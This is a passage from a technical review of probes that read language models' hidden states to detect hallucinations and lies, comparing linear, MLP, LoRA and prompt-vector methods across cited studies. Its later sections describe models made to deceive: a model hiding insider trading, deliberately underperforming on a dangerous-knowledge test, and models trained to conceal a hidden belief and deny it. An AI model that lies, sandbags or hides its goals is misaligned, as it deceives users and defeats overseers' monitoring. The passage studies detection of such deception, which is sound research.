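
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c-t)$$

This equals 2 when the word fits and 0 when it doesn't. The MLP would have an AUROC of 1.0 and every linear probe would have 0.5, so an experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model stores correctness non-linearly.

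Real hidden states aren't purely additive, since LDA scored between 0.61 and 0.71. The model must have partly worked out for itself whether the word fits, which adds a third term:

$$x = m + c\,u + t\,v + ct\,r$$

The class averages now differ by $2r$, which gives a linear probe something to detect. LDA's score depends on how strongly the model has stored the match, while an MLP can also calculate the match from $c$ and $t$. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe for their detector partly because a multi-layer probe can itself compute the target, which makes it hard to tell what the hidden state contained.

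Contrast-Consistent Search depends on the same third term. Its subtraction cancels $c\,u$ and its centring removes $v$, leaving only $2c\,r$. Its success is therefore some evidence that models store matches of this kind.

How reliably they do so is less clear. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post about experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, reports that linear probes can detect arbitrary combinations, such as whether a statement either starts with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. A reader who tried something similar with product reviews and another model got over 90% accuracy on each separate feature but at most 75% on the combination. A linear probe can reach 75% by classifying three of the four cases correctly, so that attempt found no sign that the model had stored the combination.

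Even when a model stores the match, a regularised probe can find it hard to use. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear probe needs much larger weights to read the exclusive-or of two inputs than to read either input, so an L2 penalty favours the simpler feature. Bhandari and colleagues had so much data that their penalty was negligible, but the penalty could matter in a smaller study with the same labels.

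Model size probably matters too. Adding "False" after an answer is much like negating a statement, and Bao and colleagues found that linear probes transferred to negated statements on more topics in larger models. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also reports that linear probes for correctness need fewer training examples in larger models. If the exclusive-or explanation is right, the MLP's lead should shrink as models grow, but Bhandari and colleagues tested no models above about 3 billion parameters.

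### How an MLP can bring the cues back

The exclusive-or also weakens the protection against cues. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. An MLP could predict that the word fits whenever a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False". It would be right 70% of the time without any information about truth.

Balancing the labels removes the effect of length alone, but not the effect of length combined with the added word. A linear probe can't compute that combination unless the language model has already stored it, so balancing protects linear probes better than MLPs. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may compute such combinations and remain vulnerable to these cues.

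Question difficulty is a likely cue. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states at the end of a question, before it had written anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly. For two of the three models they tested, another model's hidden states predicted correctness on factual questions about as well as the model's own. The other model has no access to the first one's knowledge, so much of the signal must reflect the question.

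Bhandari and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping at most one right and one wrong answer to each test question, but this only helps when the model gave both kinds. Judging by the size of its test set, Gemma did so on about 620 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions. About half of its test answers therefore come from questions where every sampled answer was right or every one was wrong, and the MLP could have combined the difficulty of those questions with the added word.

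### What happens with ordinary labels

Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the hidden state at the end of the answer with no added word.

| Model | What the MLP learned to detect | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Whether the word fits | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Whether the answer is right | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
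| Llama-3.2-3B | Whether the word fits | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whether the answer is right | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Whether the word fits | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Whether the answer is right | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

Probes trained on the new labels transferred better in five of six tests. The researchers attribute this to cues that work only on TriviaQA, which a probe can learn from ordinary labels. The Gemma and Llama results fit this explanation, because probes trained on ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere. The Qwen results don't, because the probe trained on ordinary labels was weak even on TriviaQA.

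The two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, and some of their test sets differ in size. The added word may improve detection by prompting the model to evaluate the answer. Bhandari and colleagues suggest training a probe with ordinary labels at the added word to separate this effect from that of the labels.

This table compares only MLPs. Testing whether correctness itself is non-linear would require the same comparison between an MLP and a linear probe under ordinary labels. If the MLP still did better, the exclusive-or could not be the cause of its advantage. The paper gives no test scores for these linear probes, only validation curves in an appendix. For Llama and Qwen, the LDA curves also come from probes trained on only 20,000 items, a reduction that lowered LDA's score by 0.03 to 0.05 in the main experiment.

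The researchers also took the probes trained to detect whether the word fits and tested how well they detected right answers with no word added. For Gemma, the MLP scored 0.703 and LDA 0.587. The exclusive-or explanation could account for this difference, because an MLP that calculates the match has to detect correctness along the way, while LDA can rely on the stored match alone. But the MLP's result wasn't significant for Llama or Qwen.

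Other studies with ordinary labels mostly found little advantage for MLPs. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes on Gemma-2-2B and three other models, using supplied answers to medical exam questions, rewritten in four styles. An MLP scored 0.037 higher than logistic regression on average, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. But each combination had only 200 test items, too few to rule out an advantage as large as Gemma's 0.048 in the TriviaQA experiment.

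That average gain may also come from weak regularisation. Mishra and colleagues trained on about 800 items with the default $C$ of 1.0. On answers rewritten as clinical notes, difference-in-means beat logistic regression by 0.070. They conclude that the L2 penalty hurt logistic regression. But a stronger penalty would have brought logistic regression closer to difference-in-means, so the result suggests the penalty was too weak.

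In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both classified statements more accurately than an MLP. Linear and non-linear probes performed almost equally well on supplied answers in Lee and colleagues' experiments and in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Results for generated answers are less consistent. In OpenHalDet, three neural networks beat logistic regression by 8 to 13 points on Llama-3.2-3B, but they did not use the same inputs as the regression. Ashuach and colleagues, who predicted correctness before the model answered, found similar patterns when they repeated their experiments with MLPs.

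The exclusive-or therefore plausibly explains much of the MLP's lead, but confirming this would require a well-fitted linear probe trained with ordinary labels on the same answers.

### How many dimensions does transfer need?

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how far they could compress Gemma's hidden states before the MLP stopped working. They used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the training data's overall size each accounts for, then retrained the MLP on only the top $k$ directions.

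| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not significant |

With 64 directions, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance score on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With four directions, it scored below 0.5 on PopQA at 14 of the 16 layers tested, so the largest directions may contain a cue that predicts the wrong label for obscure questions.

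The researchers conclude that transfer to PopQA relies on higher-dimensional structure, but needing 256 of these directions doesn't mean that the signal has 256 dimensions. For example, if a single truth direction were spread equally over the top 256 directions, keeping 64 of them would preserve only a quarter of its squared length.

Such a spread is plausible because the directions with the most variation may have little to do with truth. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the difference in means accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. Partial least squares, which uses the labels, also gave better detection than singular value decomposition, by 0.131 in one comparison and 0.012 in another. Repeating the PopQA test with directions chosen by partial least squares would give a better estimate of how many dimensions are needed for transfer.

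## Larger probes for free and long-form text

A chatbot's reply often runs to several paragraphs and mixes true details with invented ones. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the linear probe, either to handle such replies or to judge a model's own short answers more accurately. Some apply a larger classifier to the usual activations. Others change the activations before applying a linear probe, as the Truthfulness Separator Vector does.

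The better-supported gains have come from changing the activations, and most are 0.03 to 0.10 AUROC over a linear probe in the same paper. But none of the papers reports tuning the linear probe's L2 penalty, so a weak baseline may account for part of the gains. Only the gain from low-rank changes to the model has mostly held up on datasets unlike the training data.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

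A detector for long text needs a unit to label, such as a claim or an entity. *Simple Factuality Probes* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes on individual claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labeled entities, such as people, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a probe can flag it as the model writes it, whereas a claim often can't be checked until the sentence is complete.

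Obeso and colleagues asked five models for detailed replies to prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each reply, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a real but obscure citation can count as one. Labelling cost about $0.70 per reply, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long replies in the training data.

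The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, and Claude caught 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Suppose that 30% of entities are false, that the errors Claude misses go unlabelled, and that its false alarms are random. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only about 0.84 against these labels. The best probes score about 0.90, so either the labels are more accurate on real replies or the probes have partly learned which true entities Claude tends to wrongly flag. A more flexible probe could gain an advantage by learning that pattern better.

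### Low-rank changes to the model

The linear probe in this study scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Training minimises

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\Bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual logistic loss, $i$ runs over tokens and $s$ over entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The second sum helps because often only part of an entity is wrong. If "born in 2002" has the wrong year, a high score on the last digits is enough.

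The larger version keeps this probe and adds LoRA adapters to every layer before it. An adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where training adjusts only the two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank (width) of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapters can change the hidden states so that the probe can detect false entities more easily.

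LongFact is an existing set of prompts that ask for facts, and LongFact++ is the researchers' larger, more varied extension. The table gives AUROC on replies to prompts left out of training.

| Model | LongFact, linear | LongFact, LoRA | LongFact++, linear | LongFact++, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
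| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.889 |

The adapters raised the scores in all ten comparisons, by 0.017 to 0.056. For Llama-3.1-8B on LongFact, the share of hallucinated entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 59% to 68%. Obeso and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, but each test set has 1,000 replies containing many entities, so such a consistent gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

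The two probes learned from the same replies, so extra data can't explain the gain either. The choice of layer may explain some of it, because a linear probe might do better at a different layer. Obeso and colleagues placed both probes 95% of the way through the model and describe no search for a better position. On supplied answers, Lee and colleagues' logistic regression did better at the middle layer than at the last. Adapters can learn to carry information from the middle layers to a later one, which a plain probe can't do. The L2 penalty probably matters less here than in smaller studies, because the training replies contain tens of millions of tokens.

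When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models to say whether a sentence contained a hallucination, the answers gave an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long replies. Training the models with LoRA adapters to answer that question improved the result only marginally.

### What the adapters cost

If the adapters stay on while the model generates a reply, they also change the reply. Under the default training settings, which produced most of the scores above, GPT-4.1 rated replies from Llama-3.1-8B better with the adapters than without them only 34% of the time. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 70.9% to 67.4%.

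Obeso and colleagues avoided most of this damage by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities move from the original's. With a strong penalty, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model better 53% of the time, and MMLU accuracy was 71.2%. Detection still reached 0.890, preserving nine tenths of the gain over the linear probe. Training the adapters for Llama-3.1-8B takes less than two hours on one H100 graphics card.

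Even with adapters, the detector makes many mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions and abstain whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5. Wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

### Learned input vectors

Inserting learned vectors into the input is a way to change the activations with fewer trainable parameters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* by Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) places a few such vectors among the embeddings that represent the input tokens. The model's weights stay fixed, but the new vectors can change the hidden states of all later tokens. The vectors are trained together with a linear probe that reads one hidden state near the end of the answer. With five vectors on Qwen3-8B, the method has about 25,000 trainable parameters.

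The tests used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), all answered by the models themselves.

| Model | Dataset | Linear probe | PEP | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.027 (0.020 to 0.034) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.059 (0.040 to 0.077) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MedQA | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.005 (−0.037 to 0.048) |
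| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.094 (0.088 to 0.100) |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.062 (0.011 to 0.117) |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.034 (0.002 to 0.065) |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.113 (0.106 to 0.121) |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.079 (0.012 to 0.146) |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 0.737 | 0.838 | 0.101 (0.071 to 0.130) |

Eight of the nine intervals exclude zero, so sampling error in the test sets can't explain most of these gains. Mrykhin and Malykh used validation data to choose the linear probe's layer, which makes their baseline fairer in that respect than the one in the LoRA comparison.

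But they left the baseline's $C$ at the default of 1.0, and the scores suggest overfitting. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, the linear probe gets worse as the model grows and the probe's weights increase from 1,024 to 5,120, with the same number of training answers. Tuning $C$ can make a difference nearly as large as PEP's biggest gains, as Rathmayr and colleagues found on RAGTruth. A weak penalty is a less convincing explanation for PEP's gain of 0.059 on GSM8K with the smallest model, because the linear probe had about six training answers per weight.

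PEP applied before the model wrote its answer beat the linear probe applied afterwards in eight of nine cases. This may be because the learned vectors are very effective, or because the linear probe made poor use of the answer.

PEP takes much more compute to train than a probe on stored hidden states, because every update runs through the language model. Training took about 85 minutes on an H200 graphics card for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. The vectors usually worked best at the beginning of the input, where they affect every later hidden state. A detector that uses them there needs another pass through the model to judge a finished answer without influencing how the model writes it.

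### MLP probes on single tokens

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) argue that linear probes miss non-linear patterns in long text. They trained linear and MLP probes on Qwen2.5-7B, using entity labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced with web search. They report that the MLP did better on most measures, but their results don't support a firm conclusion.

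Their AUROC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places for every probe. The other columns help to show which measure the figures are. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the probe flags. Together with accuracy, they determine what share of all tokens is hallucinated:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1 - 2\,\text{recall} + \text{recall}/\text{precision}}$$

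On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the figures for both probes imply that 2.9% of tokens are hallucinated. The two results would be very unlikely to match if the column weren't accuracy. High accuracy means little when hallucinated tokens are so rare. A detector that flagged nothing would be 97.1% accurate, better than either probe.

On LongFact, the same calculation gives a share of 18% for the linear probe and 9% for the MLP. Both should have the same test set, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If 9% is right, the linear probe's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 0.949, almost equal to the MLP's 0.953.

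The share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate is a more useful measure. On this measure, the MLP beats the linear probe by 0.013 on LongFact, 0.029 on an augmented version of LongFact and 0.035 on HealthBench, all reported without confidence intervals. The lead is much larger on TriviaQA, where the MLP scores 0.6891 and the linear probe 0.173. But the MLP's score there may be a copying error, because it is identical to the linear probe's score on LongFact.

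It is also unclear whether the linear probe was trained with the same loss function and automatic layer search, which Liang and Wang present as parts of the MLP method. The part of the loss that gives more weight to hard-to-classify tokens matters far more than the probe's architecture, since removing it lowered the reported AUROC by 0.372. They describe the language model as frozen, but another part of the loss keeps LoRA adapters from changing its output too much, so the MLP's input may have been altered activations.

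### Averaging probes across depth

Using more layers predates most of these methods. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, 2023) trained a probe on each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, then combined the predictions with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (*HalluTracer*, 2026) tested whether learned weights like these are useful.

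HalluTracer fits logistic regressions to the attention heads in each layer and keeps the head that best separates the training data. It then averages the scores of all $m$ layers, before they become probabilities:

$$\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{m}(w_l\cdot a_l+b_l)$$

Here $a_l$ is the chosen head's activation in layer $l$. This is still a weighted sum of activations, so HalluTracer is a linear probe with a larger input. For Llama-3.1-8B, each round of training fits 3,072 small regressions, but running the trained detector takes very little computation.

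Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaging the layers' scores with equal weights gave 0.897, compared with 0.875 for the best single layer. The gain ranged from 0.006 to 0.052. Using LDA to learn a weight for each layer gave 0.896. Reweighting can add little because the layers' scores overlap so much. With one sixteenth of the training data, the learned weights did worse than equal weights in every case.

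The single-layer baseline was weaker than it could have been because it used only one attention head, typically 128 numbers, instead of the whole hidden state, and set $C$ to 1. Guo and colleagues also tried HalluTracer with whole hidden states, which added about 0.02 on HELM, the dataset where averaging had helped most. They didn't report a single-layer probe on whole hidden states. Lee and colleagues, who used whole hidden states and a strong penalty, gained almost nothing from averaging layers.

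All 18 comparisons use statements supplied in the prompt. Only the TruthfulQA test uses answers the models wrote, and HalluTracer makes its prediction before the answer begins, so it can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong but not which of two answers to the same question is false. Its scores on this test ranged from 0.712 to 0.810. The difference from SIVR-PD, a method that learns how to combine layers, ranged from −0.003 to +0.036, while HalluTracer's own score varied by 0.013 to 0.044 between test folds. The paper doesn't give a single-layer score for TruthfulQA, so we don't know whether averaging helps on generated answers.

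HalluTracer also beat Han and colleagues' factuality probe by wide margins, but that baseline looks faulty. On one set of simple true and false statements, the probe scored 0.977 with Mistral-Small-24B but only 0.527 with Llama-2-7B. Another linear method, based on attention heads, scored at least 0.945 with every model.

### A larger detector called DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *HALT*, describes a detector that reads one middle layer with either an MLP or a small transformer and has between 3 and 37 million parameters. This detector is unrelated to the DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX*. It can assess the finished answer or use only the question. Using only the question lets a system send risky questions to a stronger model.

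On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the detector scored 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer. The main comparison has no linear probe, so these scores don't show what the extra parameters add. The paper's largest reported gain, 13 points on NQ Open, comes from comparing the detector with a version of HaloScope that reads only the question. When both methods read the answer, the detector leads by 2.6 points.

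Comparison with HaloScope is also a weak test of the architecture because HaloScope makes little use of truth labels, while Bhatnagar and colleagues trained on answers labelled by GPT-4o. Some of HaloScope's scores also look wrong, since its results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b are identical to two decimal places on both NQ Open and MMLU-Pro.

The researchers estimate that the extra computation is less than 0.1% of what the model uses to generate one token. This is true of their smallest MLP, which needs about 0.04% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but their largest needs about 0.5%. Both amounts are negligible compared with methods that run the language model again.

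### Gains on new datasets

The LoRA and PEP papers both compare their method with a linear probe on datasets left out of training.

| Method | Model | New dataset | Linear probe | Larger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B | HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 0.864 | 0.875 |
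| PEP | Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| PEP | Gemma 3 12B | MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| PEP | Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The adapters' gain on HealthBench is almost as large as on LongFact. HealthBench is fairly close to the training data, because the training prompts included medical topics and Claude labelled both sets. MATH is a harder test, since the task is to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The smaller model kept its full gain on MATH, but the 70-billion-parameter model's gain shrank to 0.011, which is within the noise for 500 solutions. For the larger model, the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate also fell, from 69% to 65%.

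PEP's gains mostly disappeared on new datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh regard only the TriviaQA result as clearly meaningful, and even there PEP scored 0.625. Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer for their detector, with most scores between 0.75 and 0.93 when it had access to the answer. They fixed the layer in advance, which makes the test more reliable, but they don't report scores for a linear probe for comparison. Guo and colleagues report no test on new datasets.

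*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that leading detectors owed much of their performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. Once the researchers controlled for it, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes, and every method was close to random on new datasets.

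Changing a probe's training data can matter more than adding LoRA adapters. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on either short TriviaQA answers or long replies. When tested on long replies, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long replies, regardless of the number of training examples. This gap is more than twice the usual gain from LoRA. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long replies scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

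## Simple and complex probes for detecting lies

Most of the detectors described so far look for errors, which a model may not recognise. A lie should be easier to detect, because the hidden states may contain signs of the true answer while the model gives a false one. But to test a lie detector, researchers need evidence that the model had information indicating that its statement was false.

Linear probes detect lies well when researchers instruct a model to lie, but less reliably when the model has been trained to conceal something. On models trained this way, larger probes have barely improved detection, but the choice of the probe's training data has made a large difference.

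### Apollo Research's probe

The best-known linear lie detector comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues took the honest and deceptive prompts that Zou and colleagues had used for Linear Artificial Tomography, and put the same factual statement after both. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement, which usually reveal whether it is true, and trained logistic regression to tell the honest prompts from the deceptive ones.

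They tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations. The model played a dishonest car salesman, hid its use of insider tips while acting as a trading bot, and deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. The probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

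The detection rate is weaker evidence than the AUROC because it compares deceptive replies with chat about unrelated subjects. A probe could do well on that comparison by responding to the topic of deception, without recognising lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues share this concern because ordinary chat scored very low and the probe sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception.

The detection rate also depends on a questionable threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe judges each reply by its average score. Using average scores for the threshold as well lowered the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. This is surprising, since averages usually vary less than single-token scores, which should lower the threshold and catch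 more lies. One possible explanation is that some short chat replies had high averages but contributed few tokens to the original calculation. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the study, describes four variations on the probe:

| Change to the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Train on stories in which a character has an incentive to lie | Separates deceptive from honest replies well, but not from ordinary chat |
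| Add the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then probe | Separates deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly |
| Use sparse-autoencoder features | Somewhat worse on every test |
| Train on one question about deception, with no context | Poor |

All of these variations keep the linear classifier, so the study compares training data and inputs rather than types of classifier. When GPT-4o was asked to read each transcript and judge whether Llama had been deceptive, it did about as well as the best probes, although the researchers had spent more effort improving the probes.

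### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped that some would mark deception more clearly than the raw activations do.

Each feature is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, set to zero when the sum falls below a threshold. A linear probe on these features is therefore non-linear in the original hidden state. It resembles an MLP probe with one very wide hidden layer, except that this layer was not trained on the truth labels.

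*Beyond Liars' Bench* compares raw activations with autoencoder features as inputs to probes on Gemma-2-27B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features and four sets of lies. Logistic regression trained on other deceptive replies averaged 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on the features. Both scores are at chance, so this test can't show which input is better. A second test is more informative because the probes were trained on half of each set of lies and tested on the other half. Both inputs then averaged 0.77.

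Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results from sparse autoencoder features than from raw activations when the probe received each feature's highest value across all tokens. Their tasks didn't involve lies. They used a version of GPT-4o to detect harmful content, the sentiment of film reviews and wrong answers to factual questions. The raw-activation baseline was reasonably strong, since they tuned its penalty and settled on a $C$ of 0.001, the value that Lee and colleagues used. They still recommend the simpler method of asking the model about the passage and training an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state just before it answers, if there is enough compute for an extra run of the model.

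### Hidden states under instructions to deceive

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how an instruction to lie changes a model's hidden states. They gave models honest, neutral or deceptive instructions and asked whether factual statements were true. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one.

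Linear probes could predict the model's answer before it appeared, whichever instruction the model had received. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual signal and reverses the answer in later layers. But their probes learned to predict the answer, which under the deceptive instruction is mostly the reverse of the truth, so a probe can succeed by detecting either the truth or the coming answer. To separate the two, researchers could train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its scores would stay the same if it detected truth and reverse if it detected the coming answer.

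The researchers also averaged the autoencoder features over all statements and compared the averages between instructions. Honest and neutral instructions gave almost the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Deceptive instructions shifted the averages greatly, with the sharpest changes in Llama around layers 10 to 16. The shift appeared even for varied statements on which the two main directions of variation failed to separate true from false.

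These averages reveal little about truth, however. Suppose a hidden state under instruction $I$ is

$$x = m_I + \tau\, t_I$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Averaged over equal numbers of true and false statements, the second term disappears and only $m_I$ remains. Autoencoder features aren't linear, so the cancellation is only approximate for them, but the measured change must come largely from the instruction itself. A detector built on it could recognise that someone had told the model to lie without recognising which statements were lies.

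### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested lie detection on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They used four detectors, two of which read activations:

- **Apollo's probe**, which the researchers rebuilt for each model.
- **Did-You-Lie**, which asks the model whether it lied and probes the hidden state at its "yes" or "no".
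- **Unrelated questions**, a logistic regression on how the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" differ across 50 questions unconnected with the possible lie.
- **A chain-of-thought judge**, which is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads both the reply and the reasoning written before it.

To train Did-You-Lie, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a city was in, then asked whether they had lied. They instructed the models to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Honest models and those that deny lying both answer "no" to the second question, so that answer alone doesn't determine whether an example is labeled as a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also added a follow-up question, but not to their training data.

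For the main test, they gave the models trivia questions with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted. Random guessing scores 0.5. Each of the three detectors other than the judge had a median score between 0.81 and 0.84 across models. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

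The judge scored above 0.9 on most models that write out their reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't, it scored 0.53, while Apollo's probe scored 0.84. A probe is therefore most useful when there is no readable reasoning to check.

### Models trained to lie

Testing detectors on lies that a model was instructed to tell is limited, because the greater concern is a model that has learned to hide a goal. To imitate this, researchers train a model to behave in some way and deny it. But the trained model may not believe that it behaves that way, or may produce the denial as a reflex. The test would then count a detector as wrong for correctly finding no lie.

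Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models of this kind and found little evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. One earlier model, trained to treat every user as a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of tests. Labels in other tests of lying are also doubtful. In one set of multiple-choice questions, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* also uses, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the answers behind the "lie" labels.

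The researchers therefore trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check for the belief, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned it. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The models trained to assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in 60% of these tests for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6.

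The detectors did much worse on these models than on instructed lies. These are median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Did-You-Lie has higher balanced accuracy than the other probe on trained models, but their AUROCs are equal. The two probes therefore rank lies above honest replies equally well, and Did-You-Lie's advantage comes from the threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary chat.

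The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had selected only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The test excluded lies where the model doesn't write down its belief, which would be much harder for the judge to catch.

A further experiment helps explain why the two probes failed. The researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to assume and conceal the user's gender. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its lower accuracy on models trained to keep the secret probably comes from that training. Apollo's probe scored only 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the secret comes from a prompt or from training.

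The choice of classifier is unlikely to explain the failures. Cooney and colleagues tuned their probes on instructed lies, searching over difference-in-means, logistic regression and a two-layer MLP. The drop occurred even though this search could select a non-linear probe.

### Larger probes on the same trained models

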